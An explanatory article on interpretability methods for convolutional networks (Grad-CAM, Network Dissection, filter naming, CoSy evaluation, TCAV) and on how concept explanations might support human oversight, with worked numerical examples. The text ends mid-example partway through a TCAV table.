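# Extracting Concepts from the Filters of Convolutional Networks to Support Human Oversight

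## What convolutional filters compute and what an explanation adds

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing many small filters. It then scores every class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Engineers choose how many filters there are and how large they are, but training sets the values inside them, and nobody specifies what each filter should respond to. A trained network therefore contains hundreds or thousands of useful but unlabeled filters. Concept extraction is the attempt to find out which of them, alone or together, respond to things people have words for, such as stripes, wheels or fur. Much of the interest in it comes from the hope that people who know which concepts drove a decision can better judge when to accept it and when to overrule it.

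In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) trace convolutional networks to character recognition in the 1990s. They became the dominant approach in computer vision after 2012, when a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest for classifying photographs. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up, according to Zeiler and Fergus (2013) in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*.

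Vision transformers, which relate the patches of an image to one another through a mechanism called attention, now match or beat convolutional networks on some tasks. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) cites better results for transformers in medical imaging. Convolution remains competitive on devices that must respond quickly using little power. For object detection, *MicroQonv* (2026) names two models with the best trade-off between accuracy and delay, YOLO26, which is convolutional throughout, and RF-DETR, which is mainly a transformer with a convolutional component. Convolutional networks are also common in medicine. A systematic review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found them in the tools used in 23 of its 34 studies, though such reviews trail practice by some years. SignalRAY,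 a commercial product that reads pets' X-rays, relies mostly on convolutional networks and processes around 50,000 radiographs a week, according to *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI*.

### From pixels to feature maps

This example uses a 3×3 filter, which has nine weights, and a 5×5-pixel greyscale image in which higher numbers mean brighter pixels. The image shows a bright vertical bar on a dark background.

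```
image           filter         feature map      after ReLU
1 1 8 8 1       -1  0  1       21  21 -21       21  21   0
1 1 8 8 1       -1  0  1       21  21 -21       21  21   0
1 1 8 8 1       -1  0  1       21  21 -21       21  21   0
1 1 8 8 1
1 1 8 8 1
```

The network places the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the nine products. The top row gives (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 8) = 7. The two rows below are identical, so the total is 21, which goes into the top-left cell of the output. The network then slides the filter one pixel to the right and repeats this. A filter of width k fits into an image of width i at (i − k) + 1 positions, so the output here is three cells wide and three high. This grid is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation.

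The result is large at the left edge of the bar, where brightness rises from left to right, and −21 at the right edge, where brightness falls. It would be 0 on an evenly bright surface, because the positive and negative weights cancel. The next operation, ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so only dark-to-bright edges remain. Detecting bright-to-dark edges requires a second filter with the signs reversed.

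Many networks then shrink the map by pooling. A window slides over the map and keeps one number at each position, usually the maximum. Max pooling over the whole 3×3 map above would leave a single 21, which shows that the area contains such an edge but not where. Small shifts of the image therefore have little effect on the pooled output.

The filter applies the same nine weights at every position, whereas a layer that linked each of the 25 pixels to each of the nine outputs separately would need 225. Sharing weights also produces what *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists as translation equivariance, which means that when a pattern moves across the image, the response to it moves correspondingly across the feature map.

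The weights in a real filter are learned through training, not written in by hand like the values −1, 0 and 1. During training, a program feeds the network labelled images, compares its scores with the right answers, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. A filter together with its feature map is called a unit. Some papers call it a "channel" or a "neuron", but others use "neuron" for a single cell of the map.

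### Why later layers respond to larger things

The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters, each covering 7×7 pixels, so it turns a colour photograph into 96 feature maps. The second layer takes those maps as input. Each of its filters applies a separate set of weights to each map and adds up the results, which lets it respond to combinations, such as an edge next to a patch of a certain colour. After five such layers, the network arranges the remaining 9,216 activations in a single list and computes its class scores from them.

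With every layer, an activation comes to depend on a wider area of the original picture. That area is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r for a plain stack of layers:

```
r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × ... × s_(l−1))
```

Here k_l is the width of the window in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of cells a window moves at each step. After two 3×3 layers with a stride of one, an activation depends on a region 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. Adding a 2×2 pooling layer with a stride of two between them widens the region to 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels. At the end of the convolutional layers, the region is 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, a network that many of the studies on concepts use, and 483 pixels wide for the deeper ResNet-50. Pixels near the centre of the region affect the activation more,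 since more paths lead from them to it.

This largely explains why early layers respond to edges and colours and later ones to parts and objects. A patch of 7×7 pixels rarely contains more than a change of brightness or hue, so a first-layer filter can detect little else. A fifth-layer filter takes input from a large part of the image and combines patterns detected by the previous four layers, and training tunes it to respond to whatever helps separate the classes.

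Zeiler and Fergus made the progression visible. They kept one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the layers backwards (undoing the pooling, rectifying, and applying the filters in reverse) to produce a pattern of pixels. They repeated this for the nine strongest activations of each unit in their sample. Layer two responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, layer three to textures such as mesh, layer four to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer five to whole objects such as keyboards. Network Dissection, a later method, measured a similar progression with labelled images. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still reprints Zeiler and Fergus's pictures.

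Image patches alone may not show what a unit responds to. The patches that most activated one of their fifth-layer units seemed to have little in common, but the reconstruction revealed that they shared grass in the background. Even the reconstructions have to be interpreted, and Nguyen, Weller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* that pictures of filters and feature maps mean little to non-experts without added words.

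### Explaining a network that already exists

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained network without changing it. Sources differ on which methods count. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes such methods as approximating a model's reasoning from its record of inputs and outputs, which fits procedures that do not examine the network's internals. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, includes any method applied after training, including analysis of the features a network has learned. Concept extraction fits only the wider definition, because it uses the network's internal activations.

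Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why the network classified a particular photograph as "zebra". A global explanation accounts for how the network treats zebras in general. Some authors use "global" only for the behaviour of the whole model, but *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) also allows global techniques on a subgroup of the data, and the images of one class are such a subgroup.

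The most familiar local explanation of an image classifier is the saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that mattered for a prediction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a way of computing one that works on a wide range of convolutional networks without retraining. Choose a class c and let yᶜ be the network's raw score for it, before the conversion into a probability. Take the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, where the units are most specific to objects but the spatial layout still exists. For every cell of every map, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly. Then average the gradients over the Z cells of each map, use the averages as weights, and add up the weighted maps:

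```
weight of map k:   αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
heatmap:           Lᶜ  = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ )
```

Suppose there are only two maps. The first has an activation of 4 in its top-left cell and an average gradient of 0.5. The second has an activation of 5 in its bottom-right cell and an average gradient of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 at top left and −1 at bottom right. ReLU sets the negative value, which counts against the class, to zero, so the heatmap highlights only the top-left cell.

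The heatmaps locate objects fairly well. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright area of each heatmap and compared it with the object's true position. The boxes failed for 56.5% of images, against 61.1% for an older gradient method on the same network. Both failure rates are high partly because the network got the class wrong for 30.4% of images.

### What a heatmap leaves out

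*Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis et al., 2024) gives a simple example of how a heatmap can mislead. Grad-CAM highlights the area around a cat's nose as important for the prediction "cat", so a viewer will probably conclude that the network relied on the nose. But it may equally have relied on the texture of the fur or on the whiskers, which occupy the same part of the image and would produce the same heatmap.

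The heatmap's low resolution is part of the problem. On VGG-16 it has 14×14 cells, so each cell covers a 16×16-pixel square of a 224×224 image, though the activations behind it can depend on a far larger area. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They multiplied the map by a second, finer map of individual pixels, which brought out the stripes, ears and eyes. This helps, but the viewer still has to decide which property of the highlighted pixels led the network to its answer.

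A heatmap may be useless when classes look alike. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps in bird classification tend to highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. A user would want to know whether a colour, a texture or the shape of a body part determined the classification.

Here, a concept is a visual property that people can recognise and that is tied to a pattern of activation in the network. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) analyses an error in which a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the raw score for "dalmatian". A heatmap could have shown that the animal's hide mattered, but the concept gives a reason that a person can test on other spotted animals. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, adds that heatmaps are local and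 give no insight into how the network encodes things internally, whereas the link between a concept and the network's internal features holds across images.

Concepts can also mislead, because naming an activation pattern makes an explanation easier to understand even if the name is wrong. Bianchi and colleagues point out that viewers read their own assumptions into heatmaps, and that the choice of example images can bias methods that start from a preselected concept.

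### Human oversight and the two loops

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when its risks call for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their example is a tool that flags bleeding in CT scans of the head. Radiologists use the flags to make diagnoses, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. EU law requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems. An organisation must assign and train people for it, and they must understand enough to notice when something is wrong and have the power to act. Explanations can contribute to that understanding, but Gaube and colleagues say only that explainability, along with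 other kinds of transparency, "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight. Their caution seems right, since a radiologist can also catch a missed bleed by looking at the scan.

The phrase "human in the loop" causes confusion here. Bianchi and colleagues use it in their subtitle for members of the public who help produce an explanation by typing words for what they see in highlighted parts of images. They have no say in any classification. Elsewhere the phrase refers to people who take part in a decision or supervise it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that it covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could override a hiring recommendation.

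Baum and Laux would limit the phrase "in the loop" to people whose contribution is required for the process to produce a decision, such as a clerk who must approve each case. Someone who can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead is "on the loop", and an overseer is someone on the loop who has the preparation and means to intervene. By this standard, a clerk who approves every case without reading it is in the loop but is not an overseer. It also follows that human work on an explanation is not evidence of human control over the system, although using the same phrase for both can suggest that it is.

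Turning unnamed filters into something an overseer could use takes five steps. The first is to find a concept, meaning a pattern of activation that recurs across images. The second is to name it in words other people would also choose. The third is to link it to the network's decision, because a network may detect spots without using them. The fourth is to check that the concept and its supposed influence match what the network computes. The fifth is to put the concept to use and test whether a person who sees the word "spotted" next to a wrong answer is more likely to reject that answer.

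## Matching single filters to named concepts

The simplest way to turn filters into concepts is to find a word for whatever activates each unit, taken separately. Zeiler and Fergus left this to the people viewing their pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated it by comparing each unit's responses with the pixel labels of annotated images. Most later methods for naming units extend this method or try to remove one of its limits.

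### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

The probe dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges several older image collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, but the other labels mark individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

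The network under study processes every Broden image, and a program records the feature map of each unit. For each unit k, the program finds the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed across all positions in all images. Each unit needs its own threshold because some units produce much larger activations than others.

Because a feature map is far coarser than the pixel labels, the program enlarges the map to the size of the labels, interpolating between neighbouring cells, and marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These pixels form the unit's mask, M_k. The concept's mask, L_c, consists of the pixels that carry the label c. The score for the pair is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts added up over the whole dataset:

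```
IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c|  /  Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|
```

The sums leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category, because those images may still contain the concept. For example, an image that nobody labelled for textures may still show something striped.

Suppose a unit's strong responses cover 200 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 300, and the two regions share 60. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 60 = 440 pixels, so the score is 60/440, or 0.14. If the regions have 200 and 320 pixels and share only 20, the score is 20/500, or 0.04. Bau and colleagues treat a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, so the second example narrowly fails to qualify. If a unit qualifies for several concepts, they name it after the highest-scoring one. To summarise a layer, they count its unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one unit.

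### Checking the names with people

Bau and colleagues tested the names on a version of AlexNet, the network design that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, trained on the 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene in Places205. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the details. People had earlier written short phrases for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Raters accepted these phrases as valid for 194 of the 256 units in the fifth and last convolutional layer, and only those units were used to compare the people's phrases with the program's names. Raters then saw 15 images with the strongest patches highlighted, together with a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether a person or the program had supplied it.

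In the fifth layer, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, against 91% of the human phrases. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method therefore does better with the objects that dominate late layers than with the colours and textures that dominate early ones. Some of the disagreements are near misses, such as a fourth-layer unit that was automatically labelled "crosswalk" but that people had described as "horizontal lines". The fifth-layer figure of 71% covers only units that people could interpret, so the automatic labels were descriptive for about 138 units, or 54% of that layer.

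A more serious weakness is that the raters saw only the patches that activated a unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit activates on the dogs and the cat and on nothing else. They compare four descriptions of it:

| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
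|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only the activating images can judge only the first column of figures, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". The next column has the opposite bias and gives "dog" a perfect score. Only IoU ranks "pet", the correct name, above both. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests, one that randomly deletes half of a concept's labels and one that adds incorrect labels. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed, including IoU. Network Dissection uses IoU, so its score is a better test of a name than the human check that Bau and colleagues used to validate it, at least for concepts in Broden.

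### The rotation experiment

Before 2017 it was unclear whether it made sense to name single units. Earlier research had found that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, naming a unit would tell us nothing specific about how the network organises what it has learned.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating AlexNet's fifth layer. A rotation replaces the 256 units with 256 new ones, each a weighted mixture of all the old ones, without losing information. For example, suppose one unit outputs 1 for lamps and another outputs 1 for grass. Rotating them by 45 degrees yields one unit that outputs 0.71 for either, and another that outputs 0.71 for grass and −0.71 for lamps. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's predictions stay the same.

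After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With smaller rotations, the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. If random mixtures of units were as meaningful as single units, the number of detectors should have stayed about the same. Training therefore seems to line up some concepts with individual units, although the task doesn't require this. The experiment also shows that interpretability is separate from accuracy, since two networks can make identical predictions and differ greatly in how many of their units match a named concept.

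The experiment counted how many concepts have a matching unit, but it did not measure how much of the network's information about, for example, lamps sits in the lamp unit. A concept may well be spread over many filters, even if one unit is named after it.

### Three objections

One objection is that the cut-off is too low. At a score of 0.04, as in the example above, only 10% of the region where the unit responds lies on the concept, and that overlap covers about 6% of the concept, which is too weak a match to call the unit a detector. Bau and colleagues reply that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks but does not justify the name given to any particular unit.

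The scores are low partly because of how they are calculated. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. A low score can therefore mean either a poor match or a good match with a small part of a large object. Anyone who relies on the names would do well to check the scores and masks too.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed vocabulary is another limit. A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear its function is, or will be labeled with a concept that merely overlaps with it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that methods based on Broden did relatively poorly on late layers of networks trained on ImageNet. They suspect this is because Broden lacks labels for the many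 animal species in ImageNet.

The most important objection for explaining decisions comes from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must activate when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben argues that units often fail both conditions, because they activate only weakly with their supposed concept and do not share its function. Overlap with labelled pixels, which IoU measures, bears only on the first condition, and testing the second requires switching units off. A label such as "wheel" is therefore best read as a hypothesis about what activates the unit.

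### From class names to free descriptions

Nguyen and Weller propose filter tagging, which needs no pixel labels. The method averages each filter's activations over all images of a class, then attaches the class name to the filters with the highest averages. One VGG-16 filter received the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", so it may respond to a black and yellow pattern. Another received "table lamp", "yurt" and "lampshade", which share a trapezoidal outline.

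The tags can also help explain errors. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a mortarboard as an academic gown, and the filters activated by the photograph carried both tags, which is consistent with both objects being in the picture. But the reader still has to work out which visual property each filter responds to, because the tags are names of classes rather than of parts such as ears or wings.

Nguyen and Weller also measured how often an image's true class was among the top 50 tags of the filters it activated. The rate reached 80% when they assigned each class as a tag to the top quarter of the filters in a layer. But with 1,000 classes, that setting gives the average filter 250 tags, which is too many to read as an explanation. They note this trade-off.

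Other methods used models that connect images with language. MILAN (2022) trained a small captioning model to describe the images that most strongly activate a unit. The model could produce any phrase, but *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) found that it tended to produce vague ones such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing".

CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The method scores a long list of words against the probe images and picks the word whose scores best follow the unit's activations across those images. Users can change the list without labelling any images, but it must contain the right word.

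MAIA (2024) gives a language model tools to view the images that activate a unit most strongly, generate new images, and edit existing ones. The model then uses the unit's responses to describe it. This resembles how a researcher would investigate a unit, but it is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to have MAIA describe 100 units of ResNet-50 for their crowd study.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A scoreboard starts with the names of the five ImageNet classes that activate the unit most and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model proposes a new concept based on the scoreboard, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general term that covers the leading entries, and the highest-scoring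 concept becomes the unit's label. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting", which scored higher than the general term "table-based exercise".

On average, 25% of the best labels LINE found were not in its starting vocabulary. This supports the complaint about fixed lists, but an ImageNet class name was still the best label found for the other three quarters of the units. Many of these networks were trained to distinguish those classes, so their late units may be close to class detectors. LINE is also biased towards whatever activates a unit most, so it can miss other concepts to which the unit responds.

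Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, question whether every unit should have a name. Their method first divides a unit's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. If the ratio is low, the unit does not respond selectively, and the method skips it. For each remaining unit, the method takes the 20 images that activate it most strongly, crops them to the active region and groups similar crops, so that a unit with several functions can receive several names. CLIP then proposes two concepts per group.

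The last step is to generate pictures of each concept and measure how many activate the unit above the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach. For one unit of ResNet-18, the images with the highest activation suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". In the test, 98% of the coat pictures passed that level but only 26% of the beard pictures did, so the method rejects the beard concept.

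Concept induction replaces the language model with formal logic. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, start from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each unit they form a positive set of images, which activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and a negative set, which activate it to at most 20%. Existing annotations list the objects in each image. A reasoning program then searches the hierarchy for a class, or a conjunction of classes, that applies to the positive images and not to the negative ones. Its measure of success is coverage:

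```
coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that do not fit) / all images
```

The method matched one unit to "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. A reader can trace the logical steps behind such a match, which is not possible with CLIP or a language model. But someone must first list the objects in the images, so the method enlarges the vocabulary but still needs labels. Dalal and colleagues applied it only to the 64 units of a dense layer near the end of a ResNet. These units take input from a whole layer and have no feature map, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on convolutional filters.

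### Testing a description on new images

A description based on the images that activate a unit most strongly will usually fit those images. A stricter test is to collect new images of the thing described and see whether they also activate the unit.

Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and accepted the label if at least 80% of the images found activated the unit. For "cross_walk", 88.7% did, while only 28.9% of the images found with other labels activated the same unit. By this rule, they confirmed labels for 20 units with concept induction, 8 with CLIP-Dissect and 27 with GPT-4, which received the object lists of the positive and negative images. But many of GPT-4's labels were broad and repeated, such as "Street Scene" and "Living Room". Its 27 units had 14 distinct labels, while the 20 units from concept induction had 19.

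The 80% rule ignores false alarms, as the pets example showed. The label "central_reservation" passed with 95.5%, but 85.0% of unrelated images also activated the unit. A person who saw that name every time the unit was active would usually be misled. If only activations of at least 60% of the unit's maximum are counted, the share of unrelated images falls to 2.9%. Another label, "building", passed the rule, but a statistical test on held-back images found no significant difference between buildings and everything else.

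Kopf and colleagues generate the images instead, which works for any description, even when no photographs of it are available. Their benchmark, CoSy, gives a description to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the generated images with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. It reports two scores. AUC (area under the curve) is the share of generated-control image pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more. A useless description scores about 0.5. MAD (mean activation difference) is the average activation on the generated images minus the average on the control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. For example, if the control images give activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the generated ones give 4 and 5, the generated image has the higher activation in six of the eight pairs, so AUC is 0.75. The averages are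 3 for the control images and 4.5 for the generated ones, and the standard deviation is 2.16, so MAD is 0.69.

Kopf and colleagues first tested the benchmark on output units, whose correct names are known because each stands for one class. True names scored an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.44, no better than chance, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 and INVERT 0.96. INVERT chooses the dataset label that best separates a unit's strong responses from its weak ones. Every method they tested generally scored lower in earlier layers, possibly because there are few words for the patterns in those layers.

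Zaigrajew and colleagues ran the benchmark again in 2026, with LINE and with Describe-and-Dissect, which captions cropped regions of the strongest images and has a language model summarise the captions. They added a correlation between a unit's activations and how well each image in the dataset matches the label, as judged by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. These are their results for ResNet-50, trained either on ImageNet or on the scenes of Places365:

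| Method | AUC, ImageNet | Correlation, ImageNet | AUC, Places365 | Correlation, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.84 | 0.057 |

LINE has the best AUC in both cases, but the comparison favours it. LINE selects the concept whose generated images activate the unit most, and CoSy then grades that concept with images from the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The correlation uses no generated images, and on that measure Describe-and-Dissect beats LINE on scenes. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT score 0.08 lower on ImageNet than in the 2024 study of the same network, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

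A deeper problem, which Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge, is that neither AUC nor MAD passes both of the sanity checks for such measures. For example, a unit that responds to all pets will respond strongly to generated pictures of dogs. The few cats among the control photographs barely lower the score, so "dog" looks like an almost perfect description of the unit. CoSy is good at exposing plainly wrong descriptions but much worse at exposing ones that are too narrow.

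The same caution applies to Ji and colleagues' activation rate, the share of generated pictures that strongly activate the unit. On ResNet-50 their method reached 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 51% for Describe-and-Dissect. However, it discards hypotheses that score below the initial average and then recomputes the average from the rest. Without the verification step the figure was 73%, which still benefits from skipping units that lack a clear preference. Users do see fewer wrong names, but part of the improvement comes from the method giving fewer names.

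Image generators also limit where these tests apply. On a network trained on satellite images, which the generator draws poorly, the activation rate fell to 75% for Ji and colleagues' method and to 43% for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar trouble with medical images, and medicine is one of the fields where overseers would most want the names to be right.

Correlation over a whole dataset passes the sanity checks, but the methods tested so far score low on it. In their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues tested five methods on 100 units of ResNet-50. They asked people whether a described concept was present in images from across a unit's range of activations, not just the strongest ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that activation rises exactly in line with the presence of the concept. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged 0.18, and a correlation of that size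 accounts for about 3% of the variation in a unit's activations. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.16, CLIP-Dissect 0.15, INVERT 0.13 and MAIA 0.12.

Some of the shortfall comes from the raters, who made errors on about 13% of images, but much of it probably comes from the descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations did best because it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations, whereas the methods built on language models tend to produce descriptions that are too specific and vary more in quality from unit to unit.

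A single name may also be too little to describe a unit. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. In an automated test on ResNet-50, the version that uses class labels scored 0.18 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4. The longer descriptions are more accurate but harder to use, and an overseer who sees only "dog" next to a unit cannot tell what kind of longer description was shortened to that word.

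### Units that respond to something missing

Nearly all of these methods start from the images that activate a unit most, so they can only identify things that are in those images. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show that this overlooks a common kind of unit that encodes the absence of a concept, meaning that adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

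Such a unit needs only a positive input from something else and a negative weight on the concept. Suppose a unit adds the activation of a "collie fur" unit and subtracts that of a "Leonberger snout" unit. With a fur activation of 4 and no snout in the picture, it outputs 4. If a snout with an activation of 3 appears, the output drops to 1. The images that activate this unit most strongly will show collies, and every method described so far would name it after them. None of those images will contain a Leonberger, because the snout would lower the unit's output and keep the image out of the set.

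ReLU hides the effect further. If the snout's activation were 6, the sum would be −2, and ReLU would turn it into 0, the same output as for a picture of an empty road. Hesse and colleagues therefore look at activations before ReLU and search for the image patches that lower them most.

To find out how common this is, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a corner of each image. In VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the patch that lowered the unit's activation most. In ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The small effect of the random patches shows that the larger drop does not come merely from disturbing the picture.

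Compositional Explanations (2020), an earlier extension of Network Dissection, can include "not" in a unit's name, as in "water and not blue", but this means only that the unit's mask and the concept's mask do not overlap. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts this method had negated, activations fell no further than with random patches, so a lack of overlap is not evidence that the concept suppresses the unit.

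In the units examined closely, the suppressing patches often came from a class similar to the one the unit supports. One unit that supports "Border Collie" responds less when parts of a Leonberger are visible. This makes sense because telling breeds apart depends partly on ruling out similar ones. The name "collie fur" would be correct for such a unit but would leave out part of the reason for the network's answer.

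A network can rely on the absence of a concept as well as its presence. In a well-known collection of skin lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, and networks learn to use them as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues created an artificial version in which every benign training image had a patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction, which penalises the network for relying on the patch when it predicts "benign", seemed to work on images without patches. But when they added patches to malignant lesions, the network recognised only 17% of them as malignant, because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the network for relying on that absence as well raised the figure to 43%.

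## Testing a chosen concept as a direction across many filters

Naming single filters works best if each concept has its own filter. This is unlikely, because the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, while Broden alone has labels for more than a thousand concepts. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measured how much better a combination of filters picks out a concept than the best single filter does.

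Each concept has one weight per filter, trained on images with pixel labels. At every position, a program adds up the weights of the filters that respond strongly there and marks the position as part of the concept if the total is above zero. On held-out images, these masks matched the labels at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 91.6% in its first. In a second task, telling whether an image contains the concept at all, combining filters in the last layer worked at least as well as the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts. Most of the exceptions are probably due to too little data, since 103 of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse had at most 20 training images. Performance on this task levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by about 50 for most other kinds of concept.

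Individual filters also serve several concepts. One filter in the last layer responds to the torsos of grazing animals and helps to mark out sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best available filter for at least 20 concepts. This is less striking given that concepts far outnumber filters in that layer, where the average was 10.7 concepts per filter.

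The names of single units still have some value, because for 82% of concepts, the last-layer filters that did well alone also tended to get larger weights in the combination.

The weights for a concept form a vector with one number per filter. This vector is a direction in the space of the layer's activations, and moving along it changes the activations of several filters together in fixed proportions. Net2Vec can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that any class score depends on that information.

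### From example images to a score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) connects such a direction to a class. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed it so that users can define a concept with example images, without labeling pixels or retraining the network.

To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", an analyst collects images of striped things and a set of random images, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations, with most of the striped images on one side. The concept activation vector is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

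The next step uses photographs of zebras. For each one, the program computes the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the layer's activations and multiplies it by the concept vector, entry by entry, adding up the products. The result is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of "striped":

```
sensitivity:   S(x) = ∇h(x) · v
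TCAV score:    (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)
```

Suppose the layer has only two filters, each with a single activation, and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra photographs give these results:

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22 |
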